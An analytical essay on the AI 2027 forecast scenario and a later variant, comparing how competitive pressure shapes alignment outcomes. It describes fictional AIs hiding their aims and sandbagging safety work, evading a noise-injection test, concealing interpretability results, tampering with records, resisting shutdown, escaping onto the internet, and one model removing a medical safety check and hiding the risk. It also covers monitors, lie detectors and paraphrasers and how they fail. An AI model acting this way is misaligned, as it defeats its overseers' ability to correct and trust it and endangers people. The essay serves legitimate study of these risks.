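# AI 2027's race and slowdown endings as a test of alignment under competitive pressure

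## The scenario, its two endings and what it means by "aligned"

AI 2027 is a forecast, written as a story, of how artificial intelligence might develop month by month between 2025 and 2030. The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. The story follows an American company that automates its own research and ends up with an AI that secretly works against it. The company then has to decide whether to stop using that AI while a Chinese rival is two months behind. In the first ending, the company keeps using the AI, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone. In the second, the company slows down and a few humans stay in charge.

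"Alignment" loosely means getting an AI to have the aims its makers intend. Both endings start from the same misaligned AI, and a competitor makes switching it off look very damaging. Together, the endings raise the question of whether an AI's alignment depends only on the AI and the people it serves, or also on those people's competitors. That question does not depend on the scenario's dates or invented names.

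### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe *AI 2027* as their best guess and say it aims for predictive accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material to make it readable. The team wrote the story forwards, one period at a time, until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played rehearsals of a crisis) and comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical work.

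The authors wrote the race ending first, as the continuation that seemed most plausible to them. They then returned to the branching point and wrote the slowdown ending by asking how humans would most likely have stayed in control, assuming they did. According to a footnote in AI 2027, this was harder because the authors had to reach a good outcome from a rather difficult situation. The race ending is therefore a forecast given the situation, while the slowdown ending also assumes a tolerable result. The two endings show what the authors think would have to go right, but they can't be treated as an experiment in which the authors changed a single vote and watched what happened.

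The *AI 2027* team recommends neither ending and says outright that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions, but it does think slowing down is a better choice than racing. The team's own proposal came later, in *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise that scenario, the United States and China strike a verified deal that holds off superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) until 2040. The team wanted *AI 2027* to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that a definite hypothesis is worth having even when it is unlikely.

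When the AI 2027 team published the scenario, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Progress was at first slower than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. But on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The change rests mainly on a report about Anthropic by the research group METR, whose most important evidence Anthropic redacted, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety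 community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

### The story up to the vote

AI 2027 centres on a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain's competitors start out three to nine months behind it. DeepCent is its fictional Chinese counterpart. OpenBrain trains its models to follow a document called the Spec, short for model specification, which sets out the goals, rules and principles that should guide a model's behaviour. OpenAI has a real document of the same name, and Anthropic has one it calls a constitution. An early version of OpenBrain's Spec combines a few vague goals, such as assisting the user and not breaking the law, with a long list of specific dos and don'ts. For most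 of the story, OpenBrain can't look inside a model to check whether the training worked.

OpenBrain's strategy is to build AIs that speed up AI research, and AI 2027 measures its success with an "R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier includes the time experiments take to run, so it doesn't measure how fast the AIs think. It covers only algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. With a multiplier of 10, half of progress is ten times as fast and the other half is unchanged, so overall progress is about five times as fast.

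The multiplier also describes only how fast research goes, not how far it can go. If human researchers would have hit diminishing returns on some line of work after five to ten years, AIs with a multiplier of 100 would hit them after roughly 18 to 36 days, and the multiplier would not get them past that point.

In the story the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, with a model called Agent-1. Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027. In February Chinese spies steal Agent-2, which gives DeepCent, by now the centre of a pooled national effort, a model to build on. Agent-3 arrives in March and can do any coding job better than the best human engineers; the multiplier is 4 at first and 10 by June. Earlier models reasoned in ordinary written language that researchers could read, but Agent-3 passes much of its reasoning along as long strings of numbers, which AI 2027 calls "neuralese" and which humans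 can't read. Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, arrives in September. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it, and the multiplier reaches about 50.

OpenBrain's safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Under public pressure, the government sets up an Oversight Committee, through which government officials and OpenBrain's leaders jointly manage the company. In October 2027, the committee must decide whether OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4. The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and stopping could let DeepCent, which is two months behind, catch up.

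In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away without fixing their cause. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is extraordinarily useful and good at office politics, and over the following months it wins the trust of OpenBrain, then the government, then the military. China's AI is also misaligned. Both countries build up robot industries and new weapons on their AIs' advice. In 2029 they agree to end the arms race by replacing both AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want both nations to flourish, but it embodies a compromise between the two misaligned AIs. For a while people live in great comfort. In mid-2030, when humans have become an obstacle to its expansion, Consensus-1 kills almost all of them within hours with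 biological weapons, and drones hunt down the few survivors.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, and questions isolated copies. Their accounts eventually contradict one another, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. It goes back to models that reason in plain English, starting with Safer-1, which is much slower at research. It then builds Safer-2, Safer-3 and, by April 2028, Safer-4, a superintelligence. During this period, the President merges the computing power of the other leading American companies into OpenBrain. DeepCent does not slow down, and its AI is misaligned. In July 2028 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a treaty, to be enforced by a new AI they design together. This AI is also called Consensus-1, but here one of the two AIs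 behind it is aligned. The two countries avoid war, poverty ends, and most countries join a world government under American control. The Oversight Committee, by now some ten to twenty executives and officials, holds power over the AIs, and AI 2027 leaves open whether it ever gives that power up.

### What the authors mean by "aligned"

AI 2027 defines misalignment in a footnote. An AI is misaligned if it has not internalised the Spec in the right way, which is to "actually robustly think in the ways the Spec mandates". Examples of the right way are pursuing all the goals in the Spec and no others, and obeying its rules in all circumstances. The stock example of a wrong way is an AI that follows the Spec only as far as this helps it get something else.

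This is a demanding standard, because an AI can behave impeccably and still fail it. Another footnote lists what OpenBrain can't rule out about a model that has passed every test so far. The model might be following the Spec for now, as a means to some other end. It might be trying to appear to follow the Spec, which looks the same wherever somebody is checking. Or it might have sincerely adopted the Spec, but only for situations like those in its training, so that it will act differently in a sufficiently new one. This last model deceives nobody and has the right motives, but it still isn't aligned, because the definition includes "in all circumstances". Alignment in AI 2027 therefore depends on both why the AI does what it does and how widely that reason applies.

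AI 2027 defines alignment as a relation between an AI and a document, the Spec. The definition doesn't mention DeepCent or anyone's welfare. If OpenBrain rewrote the Spec overnight, an unchanged AI might stop being aligned. An AI could also be perfectly aligned with a dreadful Spec, since whose goals the document ought to contain is a separate matter. AI 2027 itself uses the word this way. When Agent-4 designs Agent-5, it faces much the same problem OpenBrain faced, how to make a successor share its maker's aims, and solves it. Agent-5 is therefore "aligned" to Agent-4, an outcome that leads to human extinction even though it is one of the story's great alignment successes as engineering.

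AI 2027 applies the definition somewhat loosely. The main text describes Agent-4 as misaligned "like all its predecessors", but a box a little further on classes Agent-2 as "mostly aligned". The two descriptions are consistent if the footnote is read as setting a standard that none of OpenBrain's models up to that point meets, with "mostly" indicating how far short a model falls. The kind of shortfall also matters. A model that sometimes flatters its users and a model that plots against its makers are both misaligned by the strict standard, but they call for different treatment. AI 2027 therefore adds a category for models that are *adversarially* misaligned, meaning that they know their aims differ from the company's and are willing to scheme to achieve them.

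The main models then sort as follows.

| Model | Aligned with the Spec? | Can humans read its reasoning? | What OpenBrain has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | Mostly; it flatters people and repeats the company line | Largely, since it reasons in text | Its behaviour so far |
| Agent-3 | No, but not hostile | No | Test results that fit several explanations |
| Agent-4 | No, and hostile | No; even Agent-3 can't | Warning signs that might be false alarms |
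| Safer-1 | No | Yes | Its written reasoning |
| Safer-2 | Yes | Yes | Its written reasoning |
| Safer-4 | OpenBrain believes so | No | Arguments and tests that AIs mostly wrote |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain wants an aligned AI but ends up with the misaligned Agent-4 through a gradual process rather than a single mistake. It first trains Agent-3 to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and this works. It then trains the same model to succeed at long, difficult tasks, which gradually weakens the effects of the first training. The model's concept of honesty narrows until convenient phrasing no longer counts as lying, and lying becomes acceptable if a task requires it. Aims that began as means, such as gathering information or impressing people, become goals in themselves. Agent-3 ends up honest about the things OpenBrain's training can check, but about everything else it says what will look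 good. It does not plot, and it even makes some attempt to align Agent-4 with the Spec.

Agent-4 undergoes the same kind of training, but far more of it. AI 2027 sums up its drives as continuing to do AI research, growing in knowledge and influence, and avoiding being shut down, and compares it to a chief executive who complies with regulations only as far as he must. Agent-4 hides its real aims from OpenBrain, holds back on the safety research that might expose it, and plans to build a successor that serves it. AI 2027 acknowledges that this is one guess among several. It considers it quite plausible that an AI in Agent-4's position would care about humans to some extent, which the Agent-4 of the story hardly does.

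Safer-1 gets much the same training as Agent-4 and so acquires much the same faults, but OpenBrain can now see them. Researchers try different training methods, read the resulting models' reasoning, and compare it with the Spec. After many misaligned attempts, they find a method that produces the right goals and not just the appearance of them, and use it to create Safer-2. AI 2027 recognizes that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks nice may teach it to write nice reasoning while thinking something else, and OpenBrain avoids doing so. But a company that keeps discarding methods until the written reasoning looks right is also selecting for reasoning that looks right. This pressure is surely much weaker than that of direct training, and it may be weak enough, but AI 2027 passes quickly over the difficulty and has the method work.

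### Aligned, obedient, transparent, controlled, verified

In ordinary discussion, people often use these words interchangeably. The story usefully distinguishes them because it has so many models.

Obedience is different from alignment in AI 2027. In August 2027, OpenBrain assures the President that its systems are fully obedient. Agent-3 mostly does what it is told, apart from its lies. Agent-4 also carries out most of its tasks, partly from ingrained habit and partly because OpenBrain would notice a refusal and train it away. An AI can therefore be obedient from task to task while working to replace the people who assign the tasks. An aligned model, meanwhile, will disobey a user who asks for help with scams or bomb-making, because the Spec tells it to refuse. In the slowdown ending, the committee adds a rule that AIs should not assist with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future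 AIs. An AI aligned with the revised Spec would have to refuse some requests from OpenBrain's own executives.

A model is transparent if an overseer can see its reasoning, and a transparent model can still have bad aims. Safer-1, for example, is misaligned, and anyone can read that it is. AI 2027 puts great weight on transparency, saying that if the first AIs to automate AI research still think in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and its whole story ought to be more optimistic. Humans can't follow Safer-3's reasoning, but Safer-2 can, so OpenBrain relies on each model to oversee the next. This reassures the humans only if Safer-2 reports honestly what it reads. From Safer-3 onwards, then, the evidence that a model is aligned assumes that the model before it is aligned, and Safer-2 is the last model in the chain that people have inspected for themselves.

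An AI is controlled if it could not do serious harm even if it tried. Control therefore depends on the AI's surroundings as well as on the AI itself. Safer-1 would scheme if it could, but its overseers would notice any substantial plot, so OpenBrain can use it for alignment research even though it is misaligned. Claims of control, like claims of alignment, can be wrong. Some people at OpenBrain argue that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little damage while Agent-3 monitors it inside a secure datacentre. But Agent-4 is much smarter than its monitors, and OpenBrain has put it in charge of the company's cybersecurity.

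That leaves verification, or what people are justified in believing about the AI. After months of tests, Agent-3's behaviour is equally consistent with three hypotheses: it has internalised the Spec, it will change when circumstances do, or it is biding its time. Most of the people with access to the model wrongly settle on the first because they have no specific evidence against it. For Safer-4, OpenBrain has a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe to use) that seems to check out. But AIs wrote most of it, along with most of the tests, and the researchers know that if they have made a mistake, they will not find out until it is too late.

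In the slowdown ending, the Americans are right to trust Safer-4. It tells the Chinese AI in private that its own alignment training succeeded, and afterwards it gives the White House an accurate account of the whole conversation. Readers learn this from narration that the characters don't have. People in the race ending also have impressive evidence of alignment, much of it prepared by Agent-5, and by 2029 most of them think somebody has solved the problem. China's leaders have extensive evidence that their own AI is trustworthy, and it is about to betray them. The Americans' grounds for trusting Safer-4 by that stage are not very different in kind from those of the people who are wrong.

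### The trouble with "true goals"

The definition has a weak point that the characters in AI 2027 recognize. OpenBrain's researchers suspect that the notion of an AI's "true goals" is "probably a massive oversimplification", but they keep using it because they have no better theory.

The footnote on alignment needs something like this notion. It separates an AI that follows the Spec from one that follows the Spec *as a means to something else*, which presupposes a fact about which of the AI's aims are ends and which are means. Yet AI 2027 also describes how training blurs this distinction. A model begins to gather resources in order to be a better assistant. The thought linking the two takes up computing effort and sometimes gets in the way, so it gradually drops out, and gathering resources becomes an end in itself. Partway through, there is presumably no good answer to whether the aim is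 a means or an end. Agent-4 faces the same problem with its own goals when it sets out to build a successor in its own image. It has many conflicting tendencies and can't tell which are its real goals and which are mere urges, so it puts the question off by giving Agent-5 the simpler job of keeping Agent-4 safe and powerful.

One could define alignment without reference to true goals, so that an AI is aligned if it would act as the Spec directs in every situation it might face, whatever is going on inside it. On this reading, the clause about all circumstances defines alignment, and the distinction between means and ends is only a rough way of predicting where good behaviour will fail. This definition doesn't depend on a theory of machine psychology, which nobody has. But it makes alignment a claim about an unlimited range of situations, most of which no one can stage in advance. In some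 of them the AI is powerful enough that nobody could correct it, and a company can't test those without taking the risk it wants to assess.

The change also leaves the question of interpretation open. Training alters what Agent-3 counts as honest, so Agent-3 could be following the instruction to be honest, as it now understands the word, in every situation. Calling it misaligned requires saying that it has the wrong concept of honesty, and the Spec can't settle that by itself, because its words also need interpreting. The standard has to be what the people who wrote the Spec meant. The footnote leaves them out, but without reference to what they meant, we can't tell a right way of internalising the Spec from a wrong one.

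## What differs between the two endings, and what stays the same

The two endings share the same history up to the committee's vote. Comparing them as if only the vote differed is useful because it shows how much else had to change, although they weren't written as a controlled experiment.

### At the branch

When the committee votes, Agent-4, the circumstantial evidence against it and OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent are the same in both endings. In both, Congress is issuing subpoenas, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and foreign governments are demanding a pause. The committee hears the same briefings, and OpenBrain's chief executive proposes the same compromise of more safety training for Agent-4, better monitoring, and work at almost full speed.

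Both votes go 6–4, so if the committee has the same ten members, two of them change sides. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment. But both were equally present in the race ending, where the committee votes the other way without explanation. AI 2027 changes the vote without changing anything that might cause it. This isolates the decision, as an experimenter would want, but it also means that the endings are no evidence of how often a committee in this position would slow down.

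The vote does not remove the competition either. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and four months later, in April 2028, in the slowdown ending. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain pauses once and then resumes racing. By April 2028, it has lost its lead and begun to rebuild it. When some people beg for more time to check Safer-4, OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind.

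### What changes after the vote

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Does the difference follow from the vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | Keeps working and designs Agent-5 | Loses its shared memory; OpenBrain later shuts it down | Yes, provided Agent-4 doesn't resist |
| Alignment researchers | About ten inside the project | Several dozen outsiders join, then hundreds more | Partly; OpenBrain has to choose to invite them |
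| How later models reason | In ways humans can't follow | In English, until Safer-3 | Largely; readable reasoning costs speed |
| Alignment training | Quick fixes, which fail | Many attempts, one of which succeeds | The attempts do, the success doesn't |
| Other leading American companies | No merger | The President merges them into OpenBrain | Partly; their leaders have to cooperate |
| DeepCent's AI | Misaligned | Misaligned | No difference |

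The clearest comparison between the endings is what happens when people question Agent-4. In both, it claims that its research is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations, and the researchers grow suspicious. In the race ending, they write urgent memos to a company that is already ignoring many others.

In the slowdown ending, the researchers can act on their suspicion. With the shared memory locked, Agent-4's copies have to write to one another in English on Slack, where weaker models read everything and pick out the lies. The researchers use these lies to train a better lie detector. OpenBrain had ignored its earlier detectors because they raised so many false alarms. The researchers also take frozen copies of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and ask each the same questions about its work. The copies give inconsistent answers. Agent-4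 turns out to have mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a neural network is doing from its internal parts, and to have hidden the solution so that it can use it to align its successor to itself. The AI's behaviour and the researchers' suspicion are the same in both endings, so this difference comes from the decision to slow down.

The other changes follow less directly from the vote to slow down. The vote doesn't require OpenBrain to bring in outsiders, and five months earlier the company had sidelined or fired employees sympathetic to AI safety because it feared they would become whistleblowers. Inviting in several dozen such people is a separate decision, and a surprising one. It multiplies OpenBrain's relevant expertise by five and makes groupthink less likely.

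The return to readable reasoning depends more on the vote, since it makes the AIs much slower at research and a company racing at full speed would be unlikely to choose it. But the enlarged team explores dozens of research programmes, and the one it gives the most resources happens to be one that works. According to a note in AI 2027, OpenBrain also uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because humans alone would be too slow, and believes it can keep Agent-4 under control. In the main text, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down before it introduces Safer-1, so the order of events is unclear. Either way, an AI that was planning to corrupt its successor helps build the model the rescue depends on, and no harm results.

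The merger of the American companies also follows from the vote in a sense, because it is a response to OpenBrain's lost lead. The White House had drawn up the plan in August, before the two endings split, in case a rival threatened that lead. According to AI 2027, the takeover would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the other companies' chief executives resisted. In the slowdown ending they agree to it, promise not to sue and accept token payments for their computing power in return for places in the new organisation. Without that computing power, OpenBrain would have had no obvious way to regain the lead.

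The endings also differ in the training method. The slower pace gives the researchers roughly three months of trial and error on Safer-1, but it doesn't guarantee that any attempt will succeed. The vote and the method's success are separate, so they can combine in four ways, and the endings cover only two: OpenBrain carries on and its fixes fail, or it slows down and its method works. Neither ending shows OpenBrain giving up its lead and finding no method that works, or carrying on with quick fixes that turn out to be enough.

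AI 2027 has no ending in which OpenBrain races and alignment succeeds, or slows down and alignment fails, and this matters for any lesson about competition. If quick fixes were enough to align the AI, racing wouldn't have made alignment fail. If alignment were so hard that hundreds of researchers found nothing in three months, a three-month pause would mainly have lost OpenBrain its lead. The vote decides humanity's fate only because AI 2027 assumes that alignment is too hard for a company in a hurry but easy enough for one that takes a few months over it. That may be true, but it is an assumption about the technical problem, so observing how companies behave under pressure wouldn't settle it.

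### DeepCent takes the cheap method

The slowdown ending includes its own comparison case, DeepCent. The company has heard what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model, DeepCent-1, is misaligned in the same way. It has much less computing power than the Americans and can't slow down without falling further behind, so it looks for a quick alignment method that reduces performance only slightly. Hundreds of experts in both countries say they have one. China's leaders, giving in to wishful thinking, order DeepCent to use such a method, and the company chooses one that looks right to everyone present. The resulting model, DeepCent-2, is misaligned and later betrays China.

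DeepCent's plan is less foolish than it may sound, because it would lead to disaster only if two safeguards failed. AI 2027 explains in a note that DeepCent is hoping for a training method that works and a set of tests that would catch the misalignment if it didn't. Suppose, for illustration, that the method has a 50% chance of failing and the tests catch 90% of failures. If the two are independent, the chance of ending up with an undetected misaligned AI is 5%. But they probably aren't independent, because training can fail by producing an AI that has learned to look aligned, and such an AI will pass behavioral tests. If the tests catch hardly any failures of that kind, the chance could be close to 50%.

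DeepCent strengthens the case that pressure matters in one respect. Readers can blame the race ending on OpenBrain's leaders misreading the evidence, since they too easily persuade themselves that they have dealt with the risk. DeepCent already suspects that its AI is misaligned and uses the quick method anyway. Better evidence might not have helped, because DeepCent doesn't think it has time for a slower method.

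The comparison is imperfect, though, because DeepCent has even less expertise in aligning advanced AI than OpenBrain had in August, and it takes orders from political leaders. AI 2027 also describes alignment as a young field without agreed standards, where it is easy to find an expert to call almost any idea safe, especially the expert's own. A company with better judgement might have chosen a better method from the same list without giving up anything more.

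AI 2027 also stipulates whether the method works. One of those hundreds of experts might have been right. It is quite believable that a developer who is behind will look for a quick method, and the story gives reasons for it. The further claim that the quick method then fails rests mostly on an assumption the story has already made in OpenBrain's case, that alignment takes more time than a racing company will spend.

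### How much luck the slowdown ending needs

A natural objection to the slowdown ending is that too many things go right, and AI 2027 largely concedes this. It describes humanity as muddling through with the help of luck, shocks that wake people up, and virtuous people who win power struggles.

Some of the luck comes before the vote, so both endings share it. AI 2027 calls it "very plausible" that nobody would catch an AI like Agent-4 scheming. In the story, OpenBrain catches it partly because Agent-4 guesses wrong about how to hide. Researchers add random noise to the model's workings, which should make it worse at everything. If it gets better at alignment research instead, it was probably holding back. Agent-4 expects a test like this, so it also underperforms on some unrelated tasks to keep the alignment tasks from standing out, but it picks the wrong ones. If it had picked the right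 ones, there might have been no memo and no vote, and the story would presumably have continued much as in the race ending.

The good outcome therefore requires OpenBrain to catch Agent-4, the committee to vote to slow down, Agent-4 to submit, and the new method to work in time. AI 2027 gives no probabilities for these steps. If each had a 50% chance given the earlier ones, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

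This sort of multiplication makes any detailed story look unlikely, including the race ending. We would want to compare all the ways things could go well with all the ways they could go badly, and some of the good ones don't involve this vote. For instance, an AI in Agent-4's position might care about humans after all. Most of the people the authors have talked to at leading AI companies don't expect to need a slowdown, because they expect the AIs to be aligned. The objection is right about the slowdown ending, but showing that a good outcome is improbable takes more argument.

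A more specific objection is that Agent-4, which runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, does nothing to stop the committee from locking its shared memory. It could have planted a backdoor into the network, let a competitor steal a copy of it in a way it could later deny, or leaked embarrassing facts about the committee members who wanted to slow down. These moves are risky, but so is waiting for a vote that might go against it.

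One can defend the story in several ways. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research and much worse at politics. The committee might have made its decision out of Agent-4's sight and acted before it could respond, although somebody would have had to plan and test the lock on a network that Agent-4 was guarding. One could also say that an Agent-4 capable of swaying the committee leads to the race ending. That keeps the two stories consistent but makes the slowdown ending less likely.

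AI 2027 explains why Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from its datacentre. Somebody would probably notice eventually, whereas an AI that stays put and looks trustworthy will get to design its successor. This is a good reason to wait while OpenBrain trusts Agent-4. It is much weaker once the committee has voted to slow down, because Agent-4 can no longer count on designing Agent-5.

Kokotajlo has since accepted the objection. In his comments on the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario by another author, he says a flaw in the slowdown ending is that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", when realistically it would probably find some way to resist.

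### Closer rivals, and an Agent-4 that fights back

The two main changes in the later scenario are that OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind it, and that Agent-4 resists being shut down. The scenario also makes alignment slightly easier, the American government somewhat more competent, and the AIs' persuasion more important. It keeps the same dates to avoid adding another difference.

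With rivals so close, the companies rush their products out. In mid-2027 a hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication. The model removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the program faster, and four patients die. Its logs show that it had identified the overdose risk and did not report it. Public anger follows, Congress passes new rules, and NeuroMorph raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain.

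Agent-4, expecting trouble, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The copy allies with DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned, and makes that model far more capable. After the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other's alignment. Elara-3 is aligned, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human scientists can't draw a clear conclusion. The White House decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned and has OpenBrain shut it down.

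By this time Agent-4 has copies elsewhere. It releases itself on the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments, telling them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen countries take it in. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States keeps advancing its AI. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of taking over the world at only about 10%, so they offer a deal in which humanity keeps Earth and the AIs divide the rest of the universe. The Chinese AI gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the other quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. To enforce the treaty while new chips are in production, governments switch off about 90% of the world's computing power for AI. In the long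 run people live well under a world government led by the United States, but they have lost three quarters of what they might have had.

Elaris is the most interesting case for the question of competition. At first it refuses to use reasoning that humans can't read, because it values its reputation for reliability. As it falls behind, it gives in, adopts the opaque method with the help of NeuroMorph's safety research, and gets an aligned AI. This is fairly close to a combination missing from AI 2027, in which a developer gives in to pressure and still succeeds, though Elaris isn't purely racing, since it spends more on safety than OpenBrain. But the author says that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Elaris and DeepCent are both losing ground and both want a method that doesn't reduce performance too much, and their outcomes depend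 considerably on how hard the author of each story believes alignment to be.

The author also thinks closer competition has both good and bad effects. It gives companies a reason to move computing power from safety to capabilities, which he expects to make a catastrophe more likely. But it also gets powerful models into public use sooner, which alerts people to the danger, and it raises both the chance that at least one developer gets alignment right and the chance that one gets it badly wrong. He gives the shift of computing power away from safety little weight in his plot because OpenBrain in AI 2027 was already using only 3% of its computing power for alignment. By his reasoning, the race had done most of its damage to OpenBrain's safety work before the company had a close American rival.

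### What stories can be evidence of

A story can show that an outcome is coherent. The race ending shows, through a series of understandable steps, how a company could keep using an AI it had grounds to distrust. Writing the steps out also exposes the assumptions. "Slow down and fix the problem" involves several decisions, and a story has to specify whom the company brings in, what they try, and what Agent-4 does in the meantime. Readers found the gap around the shared memory because the story was specific enough to reveal it.

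The later scenario finishes close to the slowdown ending, again with a Consensus-1 that enforces a treaty. This similarity is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts would be, because both scenarios came from the same small group. Lifland and Kokotajlo helped choose what happens in the later scenario, and its author took the idea of Consensus-1 from AI 2027. He had tried two other endings and run into problems with both, and he was surprised to finish so near the slowdown ending. He says he doesn't know whether the similarity reflects something real about the situation or his own lack of imagination.

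Stories are least useful for showing how likely an outcome is. The forecasting record behind AI 2027 helps in judging when its events might happen, but not which ending is more likely. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a scenario that correctly predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. When he and Lifland graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025, they found that progress had been somewhat slower than predicted, which is a respectable result for such a detailed forecast. But every prediction they graded concerns the period before the branch, which the two endings share, so even a perfect score would have supported both equally.

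The graded part of the scenario is also the part AI 2027 presents with the most confidence. Up to the end of 2026, the scenario largely extends trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. AI 2027 says its forecast is much less grounded after that, and by the time of the vote it compares guessing what the AIs will do to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. Extending trends can't predict a committee's 6–4 vote or the success of a new training method. Judging how likely either ending is would require evidence about those steps, such as whether companies stop using models they have reason to suspect, and whether a model's written reasoning remains a reliable guide to what it will do.

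## The cost of safety measures

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain accepts a slower AI because people can read what it is thinking. The capability, time or money a developer gives up to build an AI safely is usually called the alignment tax. Its size is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to measure it in real models.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term "alignment tax". In a 2019 talk he divided work on the tax into reducing it and getting developers to accept it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic with the first study of the tax, in 2021. They found that fairly simple ways of making a model helpful, honest and harmless did not reduce the performance of large models. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, distinguished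 three taxes: a worse model, the expense of aligning it, and the time before the company can release it.

Safety measures can put a developer at a disadvantage to its rivals in four ways. Its model may be less capable. The model may be equally capable but arrive later. It may cost more to run, for example because a second AI has to monitor it. Or the developer may limit what it offers, either by not releasing a model or by releasing one that refuses some customer requests.

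All four occur in AI 2027. Safer-1 is less capable than Agent-4, and OpenBrain spends all of October 2027 training it, so the company ends the month with a weaker AI than it had in September. A note in AI 2027 estimates the running cost of monitoring Agent-4. If OpenBrain uses 1% of its computing power on a monitor that needs a tenth as much as Agent-4 to run, it can check about a tenth of Agent-4's computation. Checking all of it would take roughly 10% of OpenBrain's computing power. OpenBrain also keeps Agent-2 from the public because of its dangers, but this costs the company little, since further training is still improving the model and there is no particular reason to sell it yet.

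A safety measure can raise running costs or slow development, and which matters more depends on what the companies are competing on. A company that sells to businesses worried about their AI bills will mind the running costs more. For OpenBrain, delay is the bigger problem, because it has more computing power than DeepCent and can spare some for monitors, but it cannot make up a lost month.

### Safer-1 against Agent-4

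By October 2027, Agent-4's R&D progress multiplier has risen from about 50 to 70, while Safer-1, according to AI 2027, "has just barely reached 20x". Algorithmic research that takes Agent-4 one month therefore takes Safer-1 3.5 months. Including the half of AI progress that comes from more computing power, overall progress is 35.5 times the normal speed with Agent-4 and 10.5 times with Safer-1, a similar ratio of about 3.4 to one.

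How much the safety measures slow OpenBrain depends on the model chosen for comparison. Agent-3's multiplier was 10 in June, so Safer-1 is twice as fast as the best model OpenBrain had four months earlier. It is slower only than Agent-4, which OpenBrain has reason to think is working against the company.

Readable reasoning also can't account for the whole gap. OpenBrain builds Safer-1 on Agent-2's pretraining (the first, long stage of training, in which a model learns from text) and removes the neuralese. It adds paraphrasers, which reword the model's reasoning so that the model can't hide a code in its choice of words. For large tasks, separate copies of Safer-1 make the plan, explain it and carry it out. Each of these measures probably slows the research somewhat, but AI 2027 gives only the combined figure. The factor of 3.5 is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the slowdown from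 readable reasoning alone. The gap should also narrow as OpenBrain trains Safer-1 further.

OpenBrain relies on the slower, readable models for only a few months, while it uses them to find an alignment method. Once it believes it has one, it returns to a faster architecture like Agent-4's with Safer-3, which has a multiplier of 200 by February 2028. The safety measures therefore mostly cause delay, and whether OpenBrain can delay without falling behind depends on the size of its lead.

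### Why unreadable reasoning would be more powerful

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes numbers up through a stack of layers. Information from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the token the model outputs. If a chain of reasoning needs more sequential steps than the model has layers, the model has to write out an intermediate result and read it back in.

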